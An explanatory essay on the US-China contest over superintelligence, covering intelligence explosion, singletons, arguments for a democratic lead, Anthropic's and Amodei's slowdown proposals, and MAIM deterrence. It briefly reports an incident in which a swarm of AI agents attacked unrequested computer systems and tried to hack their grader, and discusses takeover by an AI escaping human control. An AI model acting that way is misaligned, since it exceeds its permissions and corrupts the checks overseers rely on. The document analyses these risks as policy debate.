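# The contest between great powers over who controls superhuman AI

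## What the contest is said to be about

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI) in trade, research and the military. Many strategists believe the rivalry is fundamentally about which of them will control machines more capable than people, and so decide much of what happens afterwards. No machine fully fits that description yet, and people who speak of a "race" often have different goals in mind.

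Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a world in which the United States and China dominate AI. Companies do most of the AI development, and in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. The strongest public models in December 2026 are American, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that combines many tests of ability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese models trail by some months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, though *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in performance at only around 3 percent.

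### Three possible prizes

Economic gain is the most familiar stake. A country whose firms use AI well produces more, and a country whose firms sell AI abroad earns revenue and has a large say in the technical rules. The Trump administration promised in its 2025 *AI Action Plan* that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Two countries can both have most of these gains. If AI helps Chinese hospitals read scans faster, American hospitals lose nothing and may copy the method. A country also doesn't need the best models to profit. Segal notes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

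Military advantage is relative. An air force cares how its AI-guided drones compare with the enemy's, so one country's improvement is the other's loss. But leads in weaponry have usually been temporary, because a rival can build the same weapon or find a way to counter it.

States may also compete for control of the process that produces ever more capable AI. This process depends on researchers, chips and data centres, and increasingly on AI systems that do research themselves. Whoever owns it can use the resulting AI to develop medical scanners, drones or even more capable AI. People who regard this prize as different in kind are thinking of the last use, because AI that can invent other technologies could also decide the economic and military competition.

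Public talk of an AI race rarely separates these things. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could refer to any of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more specific in 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Scholars are not much more precise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, has no single definition of a race. Its editors cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone.

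### How capable the machines would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. In the RAND collection, the editors found that most contributors' definitions also required some autonomy, meaning that the system can complete a task without a person directing each step. One AGI could draft a contract, repair a bank's software and plan a chemistry experiment, each at least as well as a good lawyer, programmer or chemist would.

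Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, generals, negotiators and engineers at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

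Transformative AI is any AI whose effects on society match or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, a system with obvious gaps in its abilities would qualify if it took over most factory and office work, while a superintelligence kept switched off in a laboratory would not.

Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence might come. According to Segal, many leaders of the top AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as developers make them larger and use more data and computing power. If so, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this, and Segal thinks progress will need new kinds of models and may run into unforeseen bottlenecks.

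In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has also acquired a second meaning. At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. That definition is broad enough to include software that recommends films. So when the Department of Energy announces awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", the phrase is not evidence that the department is trying to build anything smarter than people. The technology industry mostly writes "superintelligence" as one word, and that spelling usually has the older meaning.

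### Machines that design machines

The belief that AI could be a prize unlike others goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any person could, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

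The term now means rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. A company might have its current model write the code and run the experiments for the next one, which then does the same work faster for the model after that. Rendall and colleagues describe such feedback in software, chip quality and chip production capacity. They think its early stages are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering.

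Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the feedback matters to rivals. Suppose the leading country's AI has an ability of 110, its rival's has 100, and both improve by 10 percent a year. Ten years later, the rival is still one year behind and the leader is still 10 percent ahead. If the rate of improvement instead rises with ability, so that a system at 100 improves by 10 percent in a year and a system at 110 by 11 percent, the rival still stays one year behind, but the leader is 61 percent ahead after ten years and almost three times as capable after twelve. This result depends entirely on the assumptions that better AI speeds up AI research in proportion and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the research back.

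With most technologies, followers can catch up because copying costs less than inventing. Segal suggests that rapidly self-improving AI might reverse this, and that countries outside the leading pair could then never close the gap. The leader could also use its systems outside AI research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think that continued scaling of AI, with no collective agreement to slow down, would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a country two years ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to twenty years of ordinary progress, in weapons as well as in industry.

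The evidence for a speed-up on this scale is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant design still has to go through procurement, manufacturing and training, which faster thinking does little to shorten. If they are right, control of the AI-building process is a great asset but does not by itself decide the economic and military contests.

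### From a lead to a ruler

Strategists ask whether such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, even if they resist together. In the usual example, one state's AI can find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher at once and also run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The enemy would still have nuclear weapons but could no longer deter anyone with them. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could do this reliably. A defender can deploy decoys, move its forces at random and cut its systems off from outside networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack.

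A decisive lead might end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if everyone came to follow it and enforce it on others. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a singleton more loosely, as humanity behaving roughly like one coherent agent, and refers readers to Bostrom's later treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014).

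Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He pointed to the long movement from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. He thought a breakthrough in AI could complete it suddenly, because an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up. He did not regard a singleton as bad in itself, since it could end arms races and other problems that separate powers cannot solve among themselves. But a bad singleton would be far worse than a bad state, because its people could not leave, no neighbour could overtake it and reformers would have no better examples abroad to point to.

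Bostrom added that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. The general term for this is lock-in, where a set of rulers, values or institutions becomes very hard or impossible to change. An example would be a ruling party whose AI systems watched every citizen and army officer and never tired or changed sides.

Scholars of international relations have since made the same point in their own terms. They call the world of states an anarchy, meaning only that no ruler stands above the states. Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy. Offensive realism is the theory that states in an anarchy seek as much power as they can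 get because nobody else will protect them. If the theory is right, any state that saw a way to the top would be tempted to take it. Rendall and colleagues add a complication that older theories of empire did not have to consider. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the AI could end up at the head of the hierarchy, ruling the state that built it along with all the others.

Fear of superintelligence can do damage even if nobody reaches it. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the US government builds a guarded data centre where AI searches for weaknesses in the American power grid, so that engineers can fix them before an attacker finds them. Officials in Beijing cannot tell from outside whether the AI is repairing American networks or learning to break into Chinese ones. They build a data centre of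 their own, and American officials take it for preparation to attack. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of a takeover by whoever reaches superintelligence first could set off such a dilemma. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, so war could break out because one side expected a first strike, even though Fearon is right that such a strike is infeasible.

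There are four competing views about what to do. Those who would keep democracies ahead want the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, with a large enough lead that they can use part of it to work on safety. Advocates of deterrence want each major power to threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, so that no government thinks the attempt worth making. Supporters of joint restraint, including Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the powers would do better to agree to hold back, because the assumptions that make a race look attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Others think there is no point at which one country wins for good, and expect the advantage to go to whichever countries use AI most widely, year after year.

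## The case for keeping democracies ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that superintelligence is near, that whoever has it first will gain lasting power over everyone else, and that a dictatorship with such power would be a catastrophe, so democracies must get there first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar case since 2024, and much of the argument also appears in US government documents. Some supporters want a lead for the power it brings, while others want time to make the technology safe.

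### The premises

The argument depends on superintelligence coming soon, because otherwise there would be no reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027, and superintelligence soon after AI could do AI research. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. A month later Anthropic said that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei still expected it within one to two years, so his forecast has moved back only a little.

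Aschenbrenner supports the claim about lasting power with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and stealth. He expects superintelligence to speed up military technology about as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology in general to speed up, so that a lead of two or three years would give as great an advantage as the coalition had.

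But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would allow even the disarming first strike that Fearon doubts, with tiny drones sabotaging missiles before launch.

Past dictators needed people to enforce their orders, and soldiers and police can refuse, defect or mount a coup. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, argues that powerful AI could remove this dependence, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that obey a single leader and lie detectors that find every disloyal citizen. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and he prefers democracy because it can recognize its mistakes and change course, which a locked-in dictatorship could not do.

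An essay on the EA Forum, *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, examines how bad a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would have to be. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, its leaders would have less to fear from protest and might police speech less. But the essay concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the party intends, but he thinks the history of such regimes makes it too risky to trust. The case for keeping democracies ahead also assumes that a democratic government with the same tools would remain democratic.

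### From essays to policy

The first of the US-China Commission's November 2024 recommendations to Congress was a "Manhattan Project" to develop AGI before China. The original Manhattan Project was a secret military programme with its own laboratories. The commission instead wanted the government to give long-term contracts to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give their supplies priority.

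The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims more broadly for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", in the words of Trump's opening message. The plan would speed up data centre construction, remove regulations, sell American chips and models to allies and enforce limits on chip exports to rivals. It supports research into controlling AI systems but does not propose slowing American development for the sake of safety.

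Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" for democracies. A coalition of them would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the coalition's terms served them better than competing with it. In June 2026, Amodei was still calling for democratic countries to lead and coordinate, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

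In *2028*, Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It describes four fronts in the contest: who builds the most capable models, who adopts AI fastest at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic considers the first most important, but thinks a country with slightly worse models could still win on the others.

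The paper describes two scenarios. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling and prevents Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. It also stops distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. When American companies make a leap in 2028, China cannot match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules. In the other scenario, Washington does nothing. Chinese models stay only a few months behind, Chinese companies and the army put them to use faster, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. The United States then loses ground even though its models are still the best.

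These scenarios illustrate what Anthropic wants Congress to do, and the paper gives no probabilities for them. Neither scenario covers a large American lead ending badly, whether because China attacks to prevent it or because American AI escapes control.

### Dominance or time

People who want dominance and people who want more time to make AI safe can support the same policies for a long while, such as export controls, better security at AI companies and new data centres. Once there is a lead, they disagree about how to use it. People who want dominance value every extra month of lead and see slowing down as a waste, but the lead only helps with safety if someone uses it to slow down.

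Aschenbrenner wants democracies to stay ahead and to have time to make AI safe. He expects superintelligence to give its holder "complete dominance", but he also says the leader may need to "cash in" part of its lead. It might delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. After a six-month delay, a country that had been two years ahead would still lead by 18 months, but one that had been two months ahead would be four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects that a country with such a small lead would not dare to stop at all.

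Aschenbrenner prefers keeping democracies ahead to a treaty because he thinks a treaty would collapse. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI could decide the contest, a government that secretly broke a treaty could win before the others found out. Each government would also fear that another was about to cheat. Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

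Anthropic's argument for time is that in a close race, companies will release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate. As evidence, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers had weaker safeguards, but they are not evidence that American companies would become more careful if their lead grew.

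### Slowing down at home

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that democracies start using their lead to slow AI development, for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building AI. In an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how powerful AI goes wrong. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

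Amodei asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also wanted companies and governments in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes. If they slow down more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore also asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to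 crack down on smuggling. Holding China back gives American companies more time. Beijing rejected the plan within days.

On 30 November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again refused to support a complete halt, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. He still wanted both safety talks with China and strict export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs three chip bills in Congress.

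Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

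The next day, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while the training run waits. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies again each time a better model could have sped up the research. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain,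 and Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days may be slightly too low.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little in his November essay about international coordination. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the group would resume as slowly as it could without losing, which is close to the approach Amodei prefers from the start.

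Nobody has yet made a superintelligence safe, so any estimate of how many years it will take is a guess. But even Amodei's own figures are hard to reconcile. He wants an extra year or two, yet *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of his November essay in which he writes that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Anthropic hopes to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would only just cover the time he wants. His plan therefore depends on slowing China down, by restrictions or by agreement.

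Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more hopeful that the United States can afford to slow down. Parrack thinks the gap of months between the best American and Chinese models matters less than the much larger American advantage in compute, which would let the United States make up lost ground. Rushing can also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. And if China can steal the models, it can erase most of the American lead overnight, so time spent securing them may protect more of that lead than it uses up.

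### Whether the lead provokes China

A state that tries to get far ahead gives its rival a reason to act against it before it succeeds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects themselves if they thought American companies were close to AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the hostility to the belief that whoever reaches AGI wins.

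Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" in the early stages, and he would offer China a deal partly to prevent a desperate attack. But Chinese leaders could watch the American lead grow for months or years before Washington felt sure enough of winning to make the offer. They would also have to trust an American promise of non-interference, even though, if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, the United States would soon be able to disarm them and break the promise at no risk to itself.

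Anthropic replies that a large lead would deter aggression and give Washington something to bargain with, so that talks on safety would go better than in a close race. This is plausible, because a government that is about to catch up has little reason to accept limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants the United States to bargain by threatening to throttle China's AI development through trade. But he warns that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, the United States must be willing to give up some of its lead to get an agreement.

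Some cooperation has survived the competition so far. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while the United States still limits chip sales. But a hotline requires much smaller concessions from either side than a slowdown would, and neither has to stay behind.

### Whether anyone would spend it

The other objection is that companies may extend a lead meant for safety instead of using it to slow down. Several companies, rather than the government, hold the American lead in AI, and they are usually only a few months apart. A company that stops for six months to work on safety may lose its customers to an American competitor long before China catches up. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says that to prevent this, the companies would have to agree on what a slower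 pace means and how to check it, and the government would have to let them coordinate and then make the rules binding. He thinks nearly all the risk would remain if one major developer refused. In September he saw no interest from Trump and expected Congress to act too late.

People who want the lead for its own sake will also resist a slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Even Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), says Washington would need to secure Chinese restraint in return. Politicians who have spent years telling voters that America must beat China will find it awkward to explain why American companies should now let China catch up a little.

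Amodei answers that Anthropic has started to give up some of its own lead and that a law could make its competitors do the same. He also describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract the same talented employees. He says this works best when the most careful company is in front, but admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade-off, because Anthropic's standards are still far too low and, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place.

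Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will give up some speed without being forced to. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up only two or three days of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be a much better test because it would bind every company, but it is still only a proposal.

### Who gains from the argument

Companies that make this case also profit from it. Export controls and action against distillation hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a government campaign to sell American AI abroad would bring it customers. Stan quotes Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who points out that Anthropic competes with free Chinese models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring other companies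 to adopt tests that it already uses. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's initial public offering. Ortutay reports that the offering went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake, because he founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

Some opponents of stronger chip controls also have a financial interest. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China, and Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the position of Nvidia and Microsoft. In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to refuse service to firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China. That policy costs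 Anthropic sales, but it also stops companies that might copy its models from using them.

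## The case for deterring any bid for dominance

Keeping democracies ahead works only if China lets the United States pull away. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that it would not. They expect any government that sees a rival nearing dominance to sabotage the rival's AI project rather than submit. If every government knows this, none has much reason to seek dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

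### How the threat works

If American developers were close to building superintelligence, China's survival would be in danger whether or not they could control it. An uncontrolled AI could kill people in China as well as in the United States, while a controlled one might soon give its developers weapons that left China at their mercy. China's leaders would therefore have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

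Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

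Sabotage could begin with spying and continue with covert interference that looks like an ordinary technical fault. If that failed, a state could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance so nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

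*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the superpowers are already in a standoff, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. The paper proposes that states keep data centres vulnerable by agreeing not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. States would also build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that those running only everyday AI services could be spared. The standoff is supposed to last until inspections are good enough for states to develop more capable AI without frightening each other.

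The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A country with nuclear weapons can keep them for decades without being attacked, because its enemies threaten to respond only if it uses them. Under MAIM, the attack comes before the project is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to answer an attack.

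### The two companion policies

Terrorists don't have data centres to threaten, so Hendrycks and colleagues add a policy of nonproliferation. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and warn that AI could help a similar group make something much deadlier. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Sales would need a licence, and chips would lock themselves if moved to a forbidden country. Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and stop their models from helping with weapons.

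These measures may become harder to sustain. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer demonstrates an ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more groups can afford it.

The other companion policy is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more chips at home, buy AI-guided drones, admit more foreign AI scientists and write laws for AI agents. MAIM therefore leaves countries free to compete over most uses of AI.

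Nonproliferation and deterrence can conflict. Strong security keeps terrorists from stealing a model, but it also keeps out the foreign spies who are supposed to notice a bid for dominance. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. However, companies have no obvious way to relax their security for Chinese intelligence alone.

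### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, tested MAIM against a checklist for deterrence. Deterrence needs a red line that a rival has to cross to get what it wants. The threatening state must be able to explain the line and see when the rival crosses it. It must also have the means and the will to respond, and the response must harm the rival more than the rival hopes to gain. The rival must care about such harms and gains. Abecassis thinks the lack of a good red line is MAIM's biggest problem.

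AI research can pass gradually from people using AI tools to AI doing everything, whereas nobody could mistake a large nuclear attack for normal behaviour. A company might automate half its research one year and three quarters the next, without taking any single step that seems worth a war. Abecassis makes this objection, as do Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Abecassis fears that a rival that waits until the research is fully automated may have too little time to react.

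Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. A state could also begin with minor sabotage to show that its rival had gone too far.

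A vague threat can work when both sides recognise the worst cases. But an attack that blacks out a country is much easier to recognise than the moment when AI research no longer needs people.

Seeing inside a rival's project is also difficult. A government can photograph a data centre from space without learning what the computers inside are doing, and even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, the state might have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI.

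Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and that security at most laboratories is lax. This may be true, but it means MAIM relies on weak security, which companies are trying to fix. Any success would make rivals less certain about what those companies are building.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres, which other governments can observe more easily. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the threat would then be used to enforce something close to a halt in AI development.

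### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier version. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but both projects continue.

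Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND reached a similar conclusion in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the task is easier, because frontier development depends on a few enormous data centres and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

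The amount of damage matters because the prize is so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bid for dominance uses 1 unit of resources and success is worth 100. A government that cares only about the average result should make the bid if its chance of success is more than 1 percent, so sabotage would have to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter it. Rehman and his co-authors add that a state that gives up its project loses it just as it would to sabotage, so it may see little reason to give up before anyone attacks.

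Real governments are usually more cautious than this. Abecassis thinks a high chance of losing a huge investment, or of starting a war, might deter leaders even if the average result favoured the bid. But he thinks fear of a rival could make them take risks they would normally refuse. If sabotage alone isn't enough to deter a bid, the threatening state would have to promise further punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

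Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original one, that no state would dare make the bid.

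The threatening state must also be willing to act on its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative in which Washington fortifies its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for sabotage. They admit this would be risky, but doubt it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

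In a review of the argument, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a theory can be fairly plausible at each step and still probably fail.

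### Keeping the conflict small

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each government would watch the other's laboratories for a danger that it might not recognise until too late. They warn that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM's agreed steps and inspections would reduce it.

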